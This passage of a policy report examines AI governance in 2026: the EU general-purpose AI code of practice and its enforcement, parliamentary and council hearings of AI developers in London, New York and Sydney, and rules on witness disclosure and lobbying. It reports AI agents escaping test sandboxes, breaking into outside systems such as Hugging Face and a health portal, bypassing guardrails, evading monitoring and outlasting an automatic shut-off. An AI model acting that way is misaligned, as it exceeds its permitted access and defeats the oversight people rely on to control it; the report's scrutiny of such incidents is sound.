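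The final copyright chapter has five measures, according to EPRS (2025), the European Parliament's research service, and none of them requires developers to check other people's datasets. The companies did not get everything they wanted, because the final text requires technical safeguards against output that infringes copyright, while the third draft had asked only for reasonable efforts. Authors' groups still thought the result too weak, since writers often cannot find out whether a developer used their books.

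### How much the drafts reveal

Anyone can compare the second and third drafts to see what the chairs changed, which isn't possible with Garbarino's roundtables or the staff briefings that Anthropic and OpenAI gave in Washington. Publishing the drafts also let critics, including members of the European Parliament, object while the chairs could still change the text.

The drafts do not show who asked for a change. The public knows about the Google and Microsoft papers only because campaigners obtained them, and the campaigners presumably quoted the passages that best supported their case. The evidence also ends in March 2025. The chairs wrote the final version in private over the next four months, when, according to Nemitz and Oueslati, a few American companies had the best access.

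The American government's mission to the EU also wrote to the Commission in April to oppose the code, according to Euronews (2025). Even with a complete set of company submissions, researchers could not separate the effect of lobbying from the effect of a threatened trade dispute.

The chairs and the Commission said little in response to the charge of privileged access. The chairs wrote in the European Commission's *Third Draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* that they were trying to be "as transparent and accessible to stakeholders as possible" and listed their meetings with governments and the European Parliament. Corporate Europe Observatory asked the Commission and the AI Office for comment but had received none by publication. Chatham House's *The EU’s new AI code of practice has its critics* (2025) reported that some participants praised the process as inclusive but found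 it too fast and too technical to follow easily.

### Who signed

The Commission and the AI Board, which represents the member states, accepted the code as adequate on 1 August 2025. Amazon, Google and Microsoft were among the first to sign, according to EPR's *Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Other Tech Corporations Sign Code of Practice*. OpenAI, Anthropic and the French developer Mistral also signed. Google signed but warned that the Act and the code could slow Europe's development and use of AI.

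Meta refused to sign the code. Joel Kaplan, its head of global affairs, said that the code created legal uncertainty and went far beyond the Act. Meta had complained of "regulatory overreach" in the second draft, and the concessions in the third were evidently not enough for it. xAI signed only the safety and security chapter, which has the heaviest duties. It rejected the copyright chapter, which affected its training data, and called the rules an overreach.

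At least four of the companies that signed Trump's accord in September 2026 had already made similar promises in Europe. The code requires a developer to give named people responsibility for overseeing risk, owning it, supporting and monitoring its management, and checking that the controls work. These responsibilities resemble the accord's four layers, but the accord is stricter because it requires an outside auditor. The duty is less clear than it looks, and in October 2026 the European Commission published a legal analysis, *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026), to explain how to interpret it.

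### Enforcement since August 2026

The AI Office has been able to enforce the rules since 2 August 2026. It can demand documents, run its own evaluations of models, order changes and impose fines, according to Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026). Developers of models on the market before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply.

Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* dates the first requests to 24 August. His company represents AI developers before the EU, so he was well placed to know. Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* gives 29 August and describes two sets of requests. One set covered security, independent evaluation and the monitoring of models after release. The other went to more than 30 companies that had neither published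 a summary of their training data nor joined informal talks with the AI Office. Sparing companies already in talks is a sensible use of a small staff, and it gives developers a reason to stay in private contact with their regulator.

Virkkunen disclosed in October that the AI Office had sent information requests to OpenAI and Anthropic. The requests concerned the agents that had broken into Hugging Face and other outside organisations, according to Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Sends Information Requests to OpenAI and Anthropic* (2026), which was based on a Euronews report. The office had found the documents the two companies volunteered insufficient. American officials and legislators had mostly had to rely on such voluntary accounts.

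Legal experts disagree about whether the Act covers these incidents, probably because it regulates models on the EU market and the agents escaped during internal tests. Virkkunen says the rules cover a model's whole life cycle, according to Arab48's *قانون الذكاء الاصطناعي الأوروبي يدخل اختبار الإنفاذ العملي* (2026). If she is wrong, the duty to report incidents will not cover some of the most serious ones so far.

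Sergey Lagodinsky, a German Green in the European Parliament, complained to the Ombudsman that the code excuses developers from documenting energy use when they lack the data, although the Act requires the information (Bertuzzi, 2025, *EU lawmaker files complaint over AI Act’s energy disclosure application*). The Commission had told him that it could only accept or reject the code as a whole. If so, no elected or accountable official could correct an individual clause, whatever its origin.

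In February 2026, the Ombudswoman, Teresa Anjinho, opened an inquiry into the code's contents, not the developers' workshops. She closed it on 8 October by encouraging the Commission to fulfil the Act's aims on energy data, according to the European Ombudsman's *Ombudswoman encourages Commission to fulfil AI Act objectives for energy consumption data* (2026).

A second inquiry, prompted by a complaint from Corporate Europe Observatory, was about the European standards that the Act relies on. On 27 November, Anjinho asked the Commission for more transparency in how standards organisations develop them, according to the European Ombudsman's *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI* (2026). The code is meant to last only until standards for general-purpose models replace it, and companies also have a large role in writing those standards.

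## Companies questioned about their own incidents: London, New York and Sydney, October 2026

The EU's AI Office can order a developer to hand over documents about an incident. Elsewhere, politicians mostly had to ask companies why AI agents had got into other people's systems. This time, companies appeared as the source of the danger as well as experts on it when they answered questions in New York on 5 October 2026, in Sydney on 6 October and in London on 13 October.

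In the previous months, the companies' AI agents had left their test environments and entered outside systems without permission. *AI Round-Up* (2026), a news summary by the London law firm Fladgate, reported that by the end of September Google, Anthropic, Meta and OpenAI had all confirmed that they had failed to contain some of their models. It also cited an Axios report that OpenAI and Anthropic were investigating tens of thousands of cases in which agents had overstepped acceptable bounds. The cases ranged from bypassing a guardrail to evading monitoring, so the total gives little indication of how many were serious.

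### London: four letters and ten questions

The Commons Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee was already examining Britain's economic strategy for AI when its chair, the Labour MP Liam Byrne, wrote to the four companies on 22 September. The letters were invitations, although *OpenAI and Anthropic summoned to parliament as AI fears grow* (Koopman, 2026) called them a summons. Byrne asked each company to confirm within a week that an appropriate person would attend.

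The letters contained ten questions. According to Infobae, these covered compulsory safety tests, AISI's access to models and training data, and the personal liability of executives who approve a release. The Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee also asked whether companies would accept a duty to report serious incidents, according to its *Meta, Google, OpenAI and Anthropic invited to appear before Business Committee* (2026). By this it meant deception by a model, bypassed safeguards, unauthorised copying, and signs that human control was failing. It wanted written answers before the hearing, according to LBC's *Meta, Google, OpenAI and Anthropic to face MPs amid AI safety concerns*.

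The Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee's official witness list, *AI adoption, safety and governance* (2026), shows that three of the four companies sent someone other than the person Byrne had written to.

| Company | Whom Byrne invited | Who came | Answer on binding rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Pip White, head of UK and Ireland | Lord Booth-Smith, head of policy for Europe, the Middle East and Africa | Yes |
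| OpenAI | Tom Duff Gordon, head of policy for the same region | Tom Duff Gordon | Yes, for some matters, starting with incident reports |
| Google DeepMind | Koray Kavukcuoglu, senior vice-president | Owen Larter, senior director | No endorsement; the priority is standards |
| Meta | Derya Matras, regional vice-president | Rob Sherman, vice-president for global policy | No endorsement; Britain already has sector regulators |

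All four witnesses worked on policy, which the invitation allowed. But one of the ten questions was about the executives who approve releases, and judging by their job titles, none of the witnesses was one of those executives.

Booth-Smith was a member of the House of Lords and had been Prime Minister Rishi Sunak's chief of staff. The Business and Trade Committee had already taken an interest in Anthropic's political hiring. In its *Resignation of Matt Clifford as Chair of ARIA* (2026), Byrne asked ministers about Clifford, the former head of the government's agency for ambitious research, whom Anthropic had appointed to a global lobbying job. The government had reportedly decided at first that he could hold both jobs.

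### Two companies for binding rules, two against committing themselves

Booth-Smith told the MPs that safety rules should be compulsory and that voluntary commitments were not enough. Duff Gordon, more cautiously, supported a legal framework and an international convention, and thought relying entirely on voluntary commitments was a poor long-term plan for the most advanced models. When legislation came up, Larter and Sherman did not reject it outright, but neither would endorse it.

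Sherman's answer was consistent with what he told Parliament before the summer's incidents. In February he told the Joint Committee on Human Rights that Britain's strategy was "a really thoughtful and sensible approach", according to Computer Weekly's *Transnational AI regulation needed to protect human rights in the UK*. He expected AI to improve step by step and doubted that people would "wake up one day" to a vastly different world. Neither he nor a Microsoft executive proposed a particular law when pressed on who should be responsible when someone acts on a chatbot's bad advice.

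According to Infobae, Byrne later told Wired that the session was meant to expose these differences and show that nobody could trust voluntary self-regulation. The chair therefore had a conclusion in mind before the hearing began. That is normal for a politician, and the companies' answers were their own, but it is a reason to read the committee's later account with some care.

Duff Gordon's best evidence of good faith was OpenAI's decision not to release its model GPT-6.1 Astra. "We found it didn't refuse enough, it hadn't progressed enough with alignment," he said, according to LBC's *OpenAI 'not racing to the bottom' on AI safety, MPs told*. *Alignment* means getting a model to do what its makers and users intend. OpenAI gave up revenue by holding the model back, so the decision is some evidence of good faith. It also shows that only OpenAI could make that decision.

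Booth-Smith said that Anthropic thought its released models were safe, though it was still learning how people used them. He also told the MPs that Mythos was finding tens of thousands of software flaws a month, and that models might do real harm by helping people make biological or chemical weapons. The claim about software flaws is both a warning and an advertisement, like much of what Anthropic tells governments.

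The most useful exchange was about stopping a model already in use. MPs asked what would happen if AISI or an intelligence agency warned that a model was dangerous. Booth-Smith said Anthropic would withdraw it if the evidence was convincing, according to TVN24's *Deklaracja OpenAI i Anthropic w sprawie niebezpiecznych modeli AI*. Duff Gordon said OpenAI would treat the warning as urgent, and could halt training or cancel a release if it controlled the model. Both admitted that they do not always have that control, because other companies also run Anthropic's and OpenAI's models on their own infrastructure.

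A company may struggle to stop even a model it runs itself. Fladgate describes an incident on 20 September in which an automatic shut-off failed and the model carried on for more than two hours, until engineers stopped it by hand.

### The former employees

The committee questioned the critics first, from two o'clock. They were Daniel Kokotajlo and Steven Adler, both formerly of OpenAI; Aengus Lynch, an AI researcher; and Geoffrey Irving, formerly AISI's chief scientist. The companies followed at three and the officials at four, so MPs could question the companies about the critics' evidence straight after hearing it.

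The former employees questioned the industry's safety culture, according to the Society for Computers & Law's *House of Commons Select Committee calls for an AI Safety and Security*. They described commercial pressure, restrictive contracts and financial penalties that discourage staff from speaking up. When Kokotajlo left OpenAI, he refused to sign an agreement not to criticise the company, although he expected to lose his shares as a result. OpenAI later said it would not enforce such terms.

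No company had a reason to volunteer any of this, and outside auditors would not have found it by testing a model. This part of the hearing depended most on having dissenters present.

Kokotajlo and Adler left before the 2026 incidents, so they could explain how a developer makes decisions but had no first-hand knowledge of what went wrong this summer. Jacob Coxon, who resigned from Anthropic in September with a warning that AI might kill everyone, could perhaps have said more, but he was not on the witness list. The critics also have careers in the field. Adler co-founded Guidelight AI Standards, which presumably matters more if standards become compulsory. That interest is much smaller than a developer's, and his job title made it plain.

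### What AISI can and cannot do

AISI's director, Henry de Zoete, appeared on the last panel with two senior civil servants. He said that the institute does not certify, approve or reject models. It cannot stop a company from releasing a model that AISI considers dangerous. Cat Little, the top official at the Cabinet Office, to which AISI reports, confirmed that the whole regime was voluntary for now.

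AISI has expertise and, usually, access to models before release. It looks for dangerous abilities, tries to defeat the safeguards and suggests improvements. The government told the UK Parliament that AISI had tested more than 30 models and that its findings had led developers to change them before release. Outsiders have to take much of this on trust. In January 2026 ministers would not say whether OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and Meta had all given AISI early access to their newest models, because the government gives no "running commentary" on testing.

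In a hypothetical case, AISI finds two weeks before a release that a model gives usable help with growing a dangerous virus. It tells the developer and proposes a filter. The developer repeats the test, concludes that a novice would gain little, and releases the model on time. It may be right about the novice, but it alone decides whether to go ahead. AISI can complain to the minister, but no British law on frontier AI lets either of them prevent the release.

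The case is more plausible than it sounds. On the day of the hearing, Ken McCallum, the head of the security service MI5, said in his annual speech that his greatest worry about the misuse of AI was that it could transform biological weapons, although this had not yet happened.

Washington can also limit AISI's access. In September AISI wrote that, according to Anthropic, no organisation outside the United States had the model Mythos 5.1. The Indian Express's *UK given access to safety-test latest AI models, minister says* also cited reports that the White House had asked OpenAI and Anthropic to keep new models from British testers until an American review was complete. Kanishka Narayan, the AI minister, later announced that AISI was testing the latest generation of models, including Google's Gemini 4 Argon, but did not list them all. He conceded that a country relying on somebody else's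 technology must be "clear-eyed about the permanence of any outcome".

AISI has sometimes been slow to answer to Parliament too. The committee asked for a meeting in July and got no confirmation for almost two months, Byrne (2026) complained to de Zoete on 7 September in *Business and Trade Committee meeting*. AISI then offered a date during the party conference recess, when the MPs would be away. This was probably poor administration rather than evasion, but the committee needed AISI's evidence to judge the companies, and AISI is almost the only public body in Britain that has tested their models.

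### The committee's report and the government's response

The day after the hearing, Byrne spoke of "disarray among the tech giants" and opened a long-term inquiry, according to the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee's *House of Commons Committee opens major new inquiry into AI security risks* (2026). He also said officials had admitted that the government had not decided how or when to act. The inquiry's first report followed on 18 November, five weeks after the hearing.

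The Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee's *Guardrails for growth* (2026) lists ten gaps in Britain's protection. Most of them correspond to something a witness had said or declined to say:

- **Access and release.** AISI has no legal right to see a model, and nobody can halt one.
- **Evidence.** Developers do not have to prove that a model is safe before release, and no independent body has to verify what they claim.
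- **Conduct inside the company.** No rules cover training, containment or internal use, which is where the escapes began.
- **Reporting.** Developers have no duty to report incidents, and staff who do so have too little protection.
- **Harm.** Nobody has defined what risk is acceptable, liability is unclear, and safeguards are weak for models that a developer cannot recall once people have downloaded them.

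The committee wants an AI Safety and Security Bill in the next parliamentary session. It proposes a new regulator, separate from AISI, that could pause risky training, delay or prohibit a release and suspend a service, according to the Society for Computers & Law. AISI would supply technical evidence, ministers would decide which risks society should accept, and the regulator would enforce their decisions. The separation makes sense because developers may be more open with testers who cannot punish them, and a regulator that depended on developers' goodwill would be weak.

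Duff Gordon had already accepted compulsory incident reports. The committee went well beyond what OpenAI and Anthropic had offered on stopping a model, since both companies had promised to act on a warning only after judging it for themselves. The MPs also heard that developers apply different safety thresholds, so the same result could stop a release at one company but not at another.

The committee also makes an economic argument. It thinks Britain could export *AI assurance*, the business of testing and vouching for AI systems, and that AI would spread faster if people trusted it. Firms such as NCC Group and Mindgard would benefit, as they would from most proposals for compulsory checks.

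Before the hearing, Narayan (2026) wrote to Byrne on 23 September that the government was keeping "the full range of potential interventions under consideration". On 30 November the prime minister, Andy Burnham, appeared before the committee chairs who question him as a group. LBC's *Burnham warns AI could cause 'significant harm' without new rules* reports that he read aloud from a letter in which AISI said it was "highly uncertain" but believed AI could advance faster than people's ability to control it.

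Burnham announced a Cabinet committee on AI, which he will chair. He also wants an international agreement, the "Manchester Compact", at the G20 summit in November 2027, according to IBTimes UK's *Andy Burnham Calls for Global AI Safeguards as Risks Near 'Tipping Point'*. Under his proposals, developers would disclose risks and report incidents, and independent experts would check developers' risk management. The proposals overlap with several of the ten gaps the committee identified. But the committee had asked for a domestic bill, and its MPs had warned ministers against letting either the bill or an international agreement delay the other. Governments normally reply to a committee's report within two months, which would mean mid-January 2027.

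Two days before his appearance, Prime Minister Burnham also spoke privately to Dario Amodei of Anthropic and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind. Downing Street said he had pressed them on the pace of AI development. What they told him is not public.

### New York: sworn answers without numbers

The New York City Council had questioned companies eight days before the London hearing. It threatened to use subpoenas, which are legal orders to appear or produce documents, and its witnesses testified under oath. SpaceXAI, which makes the Grok models, did not attend.

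Julie Menin, the Council's speaker, asked OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and Google to commit to not releasing any model that failed an internal test or a test by outsiders the company had not chosen, according to ABC Color. Morgan Dwyer of OpenAI replied that the company would not release models it did not consider safe. She added that OpenAI's evaluations involved third parties and the American and British governments, and that it had delayed releases before and would do so again.

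Menin had asked about other people's tests and Dwyer answered about OpenAI's opinion, so the answer only sounds like agreement. If an outside tester failed a model and OpenAI thought the test was badly designed, Menin's rule would stop the release, but Dwyer's promise would allow it. There may be good reasons to reject Menin's rule, since a bad test could block a harmless model, but Dwyer did not openly reject it.

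The Council also asked how likely a catastrophe was, but got no figure. Logan Graham, who had briefed Congress for Anthropic, said that his company had worked for four years on measuring risks and had published estimates for certain threats, but that the process was complicated. Shane Cahill of Meta described a multi-layered safety system and said he did not want to be imprecise. Alice Friend of Google gave the fullest answer, saying that there was not yet a rigorous scientific basis for assigning precise probabilities to some catastrophic risks.

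Friend is right about catastrophes that have never happened, because there are no cases to count. The companies could say more about smaller failures. Suppose a developer runs 1,000 tests in which an agent might escape its sandbox, and none does. If the true escape rate were 3 in 1,000, about 95% of such 1,000-test runs would include at least one escape, so the developer can be fairly confident that the rate is lower. But if its agents carry out 100,000 similar tasks a day, a rate just under that limit would still mean nearly 300 escapes a day.

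Such an estimate would be rough, because real tasks differ from tests. The Council would still have learned more from it than from a description of layers, including why a clean test record is weaker evidence than it sounds.

### Sydney: one break-in, partly in private

OpenAI answered questions in Sydney the next day about its agent's June breach of a government health portal. Fladgate identifies the portal as the reporting portal for statistics from Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. Anthony Albanese, the Australian prime minister, had announced the breach during the Security Council's meeting in September.

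The Sydney hearing therefore dealt with a single break-in with a known victim, a more concrete subject than London or New York had. Part of the hearing was private, which is reasonable for details that would help the next intruder but harder to justify for the dates on which OpenAI discovered the breach and told the government. Those dates would show who was responsible for the delay of about three months between the break-in and Albanese's announcement.

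### What each method drew out

Legal compulsion made less difference to attendance than one might expect. All four companies came to London by invitation, presumably because staying away would have looked bad that week, while SpaceXAI missed the New York hearing despite talk of subpoenas. Compulsion matters more for documents, which companies can withhold without much publicity.

The oath seems to have made the New York witnesses careful, so they gave fewer numbers. An oath deters false statements of fact, but it does little about forecasts or about witnesses who answer a slightly different question from the one they were asked. Dwyer's most important admission, that self-regulation is not enough to keep AI safe, was much the same as Duff Gordon's in London, where committees seldom swear in witnesses.

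Former employees gave the committee facts about contracts and money that the companies did not want to raise, and the committee based a recommendation on protecting whistleblowers on them. Employees who had recently left also spoke in New York.

Byrne put the same ten written questions to every company and published the letters, so anyone could see that the companies disagreed and that Larter had answered a question about law with a statement about standards.

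Some of the plainest answers in London came from the officials. De Zoete and Little had no product to defend, and they briefly described the limits of their own system. If the committee had questioned only the companies, it would have learned that two of them wanted rules, but not how little power the government had without such rules.

### Do the companies want protection or rules?

Amodei had proposed in September that frontier developers receive a narrow exemption from competition law so that they could agree on safety standards. Andrew Ferguson, who chairs America's Federal Trade Commission, said he was "deeply suspicious" of companies that sought such exemptions while lobbying for regulation, and that this could look like "moat digging".

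His suspicion fits the exemption well, because an agreement among the leaders could easily become an agreement about who may join them. It fits the London evidence less well, because a duty to report incidents is most embarrassing for companies that have had them and places little burden on a start-up with nothing to report. OpenAI also told New York that it supported rules specifically for frontier models. Such rules would spare most small firms but would burden a new company trying to reach the frontier.

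Ferguson's theory also doesn't easily explain the split between the four companies. Google and Meta are among the richest companies in the world and could afford any compliance department, so if binding rules simply protected the leaders, they should have wanted them too. They may have had commercial reasons for hesitating. Meta has long released models that anyone may download, and the committee wants stronger safeguards for that kind of release. OpenAI and Anthropic mostly sell access to models they can modify or withdraw, so the same rule would burden them less.

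As Bengio told the Security Council, independent experts have confirmed how the agents behaved. McCallum and AISI are also worried, and neither has a model to sell, although AISI depends on the developers for much of what it knows. The larger fear, that people will lose control of AI altogether, is still a forecast, and AISI presented it as uncertain.

The companies can be right about the danger and still prefer the remedies that suit them. How they respond to inconvenient requests is better evidence than their general support for rules. For example, Byrne soon asked for the full text of an October report by METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, on how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research. Anthropic broadly agreed with the report's conclusions and called them serious, but the public version had passages blacked out.

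Anthropic declined on 4 December, saying that the missing passages were commercially sensitive and that publishing them could speed up other developers' work. Byrne (2026), in *METR's Report on Artificial Intelligence Research and Development at Anthropic*, replied the same day that this showed companies putting competition before public safety. That is a little unfair, because anyone who fears an AI race has a safety reason not to help competitors. But that reason applies only to publication, so Byrne asked for a copy in confidence and gave Anthropic until 11 December to send it.

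## Disclosure, oath and public record: the rules compared

When Liam Byrne asked Anthropic for the full METR report, he offered to keep it confidential. Committees can take evidence in confidence, so a company can share information with legislators without publishing it. But no general rule requires a company to tell the public what it asked a government for or what it hopes to sell. Its duties depend on how it gives its advice, and a company that testifies in public usually has to reveal more about itself than one that briefs the same legislators in private.

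### What a House witness must declare

The US House of Representatives has the most detailed disclosure rule in any of the cases, known as *Truth in Testimony*. The Congressional Research Service's *House Rule XI and Committee Rules That Govern Committee Markups and Hearings* (2025) sets out what a witness from outside government must submit with a written statement:

- a curriculum vitae;
- federal grants and contracts, and any contracts, grants or payments from foreign governments, that the witness or the organisation they represent received in the past 36 months and that relate to the hearing's subject, with amounts and sources;
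- any post as a *fiduciary*, such as a director, officer or adviser, of an organisation with an interest in the subject.

The committee has to put all this online a day before the hearing if it can, and at the latest a day after.

The rule's emphasis on government money dates from 1997, when the House adopted the rule as part of a conservative-led effort to identify witnesses who depended on federal funding, according to The New Republic. A witness must report sales to the government but not to anyone else. Ian Swanson would have had to list any related federal contract and his post at Protect AI, but not AI Radar, its customers or his own shares. So witnesses don't have to disclose the interest that matters most when a vendor asks Congress for a new requirement.

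The duty to list fiduciary posts is newer; the House added it in January 2021. In March 2020 Michèle Flournoy, a former Pentagon official, urged a House committee to invest in NATO. She named the consultancy she had co-founded but left another outside position off her disclosure, according to Sludge (2021). The duty would also apply to a House witness like John McDermid, a professor who chaired a software company when he spoke to the Lords.

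Witnesses decide for themselves what is "related" to a hearing, and each committee is responsible for checking their disclosures. POGO's *Foreign Influence at the Witness Table?*, which examined an earlier version of the rule, called this ambiguity an unintended loophole. Anthropic, for example, already had its Pentagon agreement when Logan Graham testified in December 2025. A cautious witness would list such an agreement, but another could argue that a military contract had little to do with a hearing on civilian cyber defence.

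Witnesses also say whether they represent themselves or an organisation, which affects whose funding they must report. The head of the think tank New America testified as an individual in 2021 and did not list its government funding. After The New Republic asked, its spokesperson called this an oversight. Prosecutors seldom take an interest in the forms. When the indictment of a Korea specialist mentioned one, Responsible Statecraft described the reference as rare.

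The Homeland Security Committee's own rules, printed in the Congressional Record (2025), still use the older wording, which covers the current calendar year and the two before it and omits fiduciary posts. At a hearing in January 2026, that wording would reach back only 24 months. The House rule takes precedence, but a witness who read only the committee's rules could unintentionally disclose too little.

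### The Senate, oaths and subpoenas

The Senate has no general equivalent. Its standing rules require witnesses to file a written statement at least one day ahead, according to the U.S. Senate's *United States Senate Manual, 116th Congress*. The committee's chair and senior minority member may waive this requirement, for instance when they invite someone at short notice (Congressional Research Service, 2026). Individual committees can ask for more. The public learned that Sam Altman held no equity in OpenAI from his answer to a senator's question at a 2023 subcommittee hearing.

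In both chambers, whoever chairs a hearing may put witnesses under oath. The five witnesses at an AI hearing in May 2025 took an oath under penalty of perjury, according to the House Judiciary Committee's *Protecting Our Edge* (2025).

An oath adds less legal exposure than it appears to. Section 1001 of the federal criminal code already makes it a crime to lie knowingly about something material in a committee's investigation or review, or in a document that congressional rules require, such as the Truth in Testimony form. It is less clear whether an informal demonstration for legislators counts as a "review". Neither section 1001 nor the perjury law does much when a company doesn't mention a product that nobody asked about. Swanson's shifting statistic on open-source software would be hopeless to prosecute.

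Witnesses can also leave later questions unanswered. The record of the May 2025 hearing lists written questions to four witnesses and replies from all but Swanson. Members of the Homeland Security Committee have ten business days to submit such questions, but its rules set no deadline for answers, so Swanson did not break them by not replying.

A committee could demand the answers by subpoena, though few chairs would do so over a missing questionnaire. The Homeland Security chair can issue a subpoena after notifying the senior Democrat, but only the full House can authorise its enforcement, according to the U.S. House of Representatives.

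### When a hearing becomes a briefing

The Homeland Security Committee must announce a hearing publicly, normally a week ahead, and make a transcript of every witness's testimony. It can close a hearing only if a majority votes for this in open session and on the record, for one of a few reasons. These include danger to national security, sensitive law enforcement information, and evidence that might defame someone. Protecting a company's commercial secrets is not, by itself, one of them.

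A closed hearing still produces a transcript, and a majority of the committee can release it later. Members and staff may not reveal the testimony in the meantime.

For a *Member briefing*, the committee's rules require only that the chair tell members the date, time, place and subject. They do not require a transcript, a vote to keep the public out, or a disclosure form from the company. The minority party has the right to call its own witnesses only at hearings. Anthropic's demonstration of Mythos in May 2026 was a briefing, so the committee followed its rules while leaving outsiders almost nothing to check.

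Attendees at an unclassified briefing are also freer to talk than members who have heard testimony in a closed hearing. CyberScoop got its account of the Mythos session, an unclassified briefing, from attendees.

### Lobbying reports

The Lobbying Disclosure Act of 1995 fills little of this gap. Companies that employ lobbyists must register and file quarterly reports on how much they spent, which issues and bills they worked on, which chambers and agencies they contacted, and who lobbied for them. They do not have to name the officials they met, give dates or describe what they asked for. A report might therefore show that a company lobbied the House on AI security, but not that it met with the Homeland Security Committee's staff.

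Under the Act, testimony to a committee, written answers to an official's specific question, and public comments on the record do not count as lobbying contacts. These exceptions make sense where the public can read the material, but written answers often stay private. The Act also exempts any contact that a company could not report without revealing information the law forbids it to disclose, which would include much of a classified briefing.

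The Lobbying Disclosure Act has no blanket exception for spoken briefings. A briefing counts as lobbying if the company discusses legislation, federal policy or a government contract, but a purely technical demonstration may not. The person giving the briefing may not count as a lobbyist either, because the Act excludes employees who spend less than 20% of their working time on lobbying over a quarter, which is about twelve working days, counting preparation. An engineer who briefs Congress twice in a quarter would rarely reach that threshold, so may never appear in a lobbying report.

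### Advisory committees and the EPIC case

The Federal Advisory Committee Act is stricter. It requires official advisory committees to announce their meetings, normally hold them in public, publish their papers and have a membership that is fairly balanced in the views it represents. A committee may close a session to discuss classified or commercially confidential material.

The best test of how the Act applies to AI involved the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence, which Congress created in 2018. Eric Schmidt, a former chief executive of Google, led it, and its 15 members included executives from Amazon, Microsoft, Oracle and Google. It held its early meetings in private. The Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), a research and campaign group, asked for access in September 2019 and sued two weeks later.

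The government argued that the commission was not an agency under the Freedom of Information Act, and lost in December 2019. It then argued that a body subject to that Act could not also be an advisory committee. Judge Trevor McFadden of the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia rejected this too, in *Electronic Privacy Information Center v. National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence* (2020). He ruled that Congress had required the commission to obey both the Freedom of Information Act, which opens past records, and the law on advisory committees, which opens future meetings.

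The commission announced its first public plenary for 20 July 2020, according to EPIC (2020). Its final report was due the following March, so the public saw only the last part of its work. Bloomberg Law's *Artificial Intelligence Commission Records Dispute Resolved* (2021) reported that EPIC and the commission settled in July 2021. EPIC rightly called the case a great success, but the law had covered the commission from the start, and opening it to the public still took a lawsuit and most of a year.

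Officials can lawfully avoid the Act. It does not apply to committees made up only of full-time or permanent part-time federal employees, or to those that advise the CIA. The homeland security secretary can exempt a committee, as Alejandro Mayorkas did with the AI safety board in 2024. Officials can also hear from several companies at once without creating a committee if each company gives its own opinion or the participants only exchange information. The White House's August 2026 meeting on cyber tests may well have qualified under this rule. The more formally a government takes advice, the more it has to publish, which gives it a reason to stay informal.

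### Britain

British select committees expect witnesses to declare relevant interests, but they have no standard form for listing contracts and payments. They depend on witnesses to volunteer the information and on members to ask. A peer who works for a company, such as Lord Booth-Smith of Anthropic, must enter the job in the Lords' register of interests whether or not he gives evidence.

Committees can take evidence on oath but rarely do. Misleading a committee is a contempt of Parliament, but this carries little penalty in practice. The Commons last fined anyone in 1666. In 2019 it formally admonished the political strategist Dominic Cummings for refusing to appear before a committee, and he became the prime minister's chief adviser within months.

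Parliamentary privilege is more useful because nobody can sue a witness over evidence given to a committee, so former employees with restrictive contracts can speak there safely.

The statutory lobbying register covers only consultant lobbyists, who contact ministers or the most senior civil servants on behalf of paying clients. OpenAI's Tom Duff Gordon does not have to join it, because he lobbies for his own employer. Departments separately list ministers' meetings with outside organisations, usually with a few words on the subject. Andy Burnham's talk with Dario Amodei and Demis Hassabis would be listed with no more detail than that.

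All-party parliamentary groups are informal associations of MPs and peers who share an interest. They have no official powers, but their meetings can look much like a select committee's. The group on AI held an "evidence meeting" on cyber security and privacy in a House of Lords committee room on 10 March 2025. Four of the five speakers worked for companies: AstraZeneca, Airbus Protect, Uptitude and Plexal. The fifth, the BBC's technology editor, spoke in a personal capacity.

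An outside organisation, the Big Innovation Centre, runs the group's office. Its chief executive acted as rapporteur, and it published APPG AI's *AI, Cybersecurity and Data Privacy* (2025). The paper calls itself a transcript and summary but warns that "not all points are addressed". Its action points included advocating "supportive legislation" and backing new cyber security technology, which would suit several of the speakers' employers.

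Nothing suggests that the centre slanted the record, and it disclosed who spoke and where they worked. But one outside organisation ran the meeting, decided what to leave out and published the result, and there is no official transcript to check it against. Groups must register outside help above a modest value, so the public can at least find out who provides the office.

### Brussels and NATO

The EU's Transparency Register covers both companies' own lobbyists and consultants. Companies declare their yearly lobbying budget and the legislation they track, and in practice they must register before meeting a commissioner or senior official. Since January 2025, Commission managers have also had to publish minutes of their meetings with lobbyists.

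As written, this is the strongest lobbying rule in any of the cases. The code of practice for general-purpose AI shows its limits, because independent chairs rather than Commission managers led the drafting, and the promised workshop minutes apparently never appeared. Anyone may request EU documents, but officials can refuse to release them to protect commercial interests or an unfinished decision.

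NATO has no freedom of information law. It generally considers its records for disclosure only after about 30 years, and member governments must agree to the release. It publishes its auditors' reports, and NCIA advertises many of its tenders, so outsiders learn something about what NATO buys but little about who advised the purchases. A citizen can ask a national government for its NATO papers, but national laws usually let officials withhold what they received from an international organisation.

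### The cases side by side

The table covers what outsiders can establish, so "None known" means that nobody has made such a thing public, though it may have existed.

| Case | Published record | Interests declared | Oath | Opposing witness | Independent technical check | Traceable effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Protect AI, House hearing, 2023 | Transcript and statements | Under the House rule; products not named in the written statement | Yes | Partly; others preferred existing programmes | One software flaw, rated by NIST and MITRE | None found |
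| NCC Group, Lords inquiry, 2023–24 | Transcripts and report | Employer | Not usual | Yes, including academics and developers | None known | Partial match; others asked for the same |
| Mindgard, study for DSIT, 2024 | Study, drafts and final code; replies only in summary | On the title page | No | Only through the later consultation | Readers can check the sources | Yes, in the draft's references |
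| Anthropic and Google, House hearing, 2025 | Transcript, statements and later answers | Under the House rule | Yes | None on chip exports | None of the espionage findings | Partial match with a bill that had other sponsors |
| Anthropic and OpenAI, House briefings, 2026 | None; aides' remarks only | None known | None known | None known | None known | Cannot be judged |
| OpenAI and NCIA, 2026 | Company announcement | Commercial terms not public | No | None known | None known for NATO | NATO uses the models; reasons for the choice unknown |
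| Homeland Security board, 2024 | Members' names and final framework | Employers | No | Three civil rights and liberties groups | None known | Voluntary framework; authorship of each part unknown |
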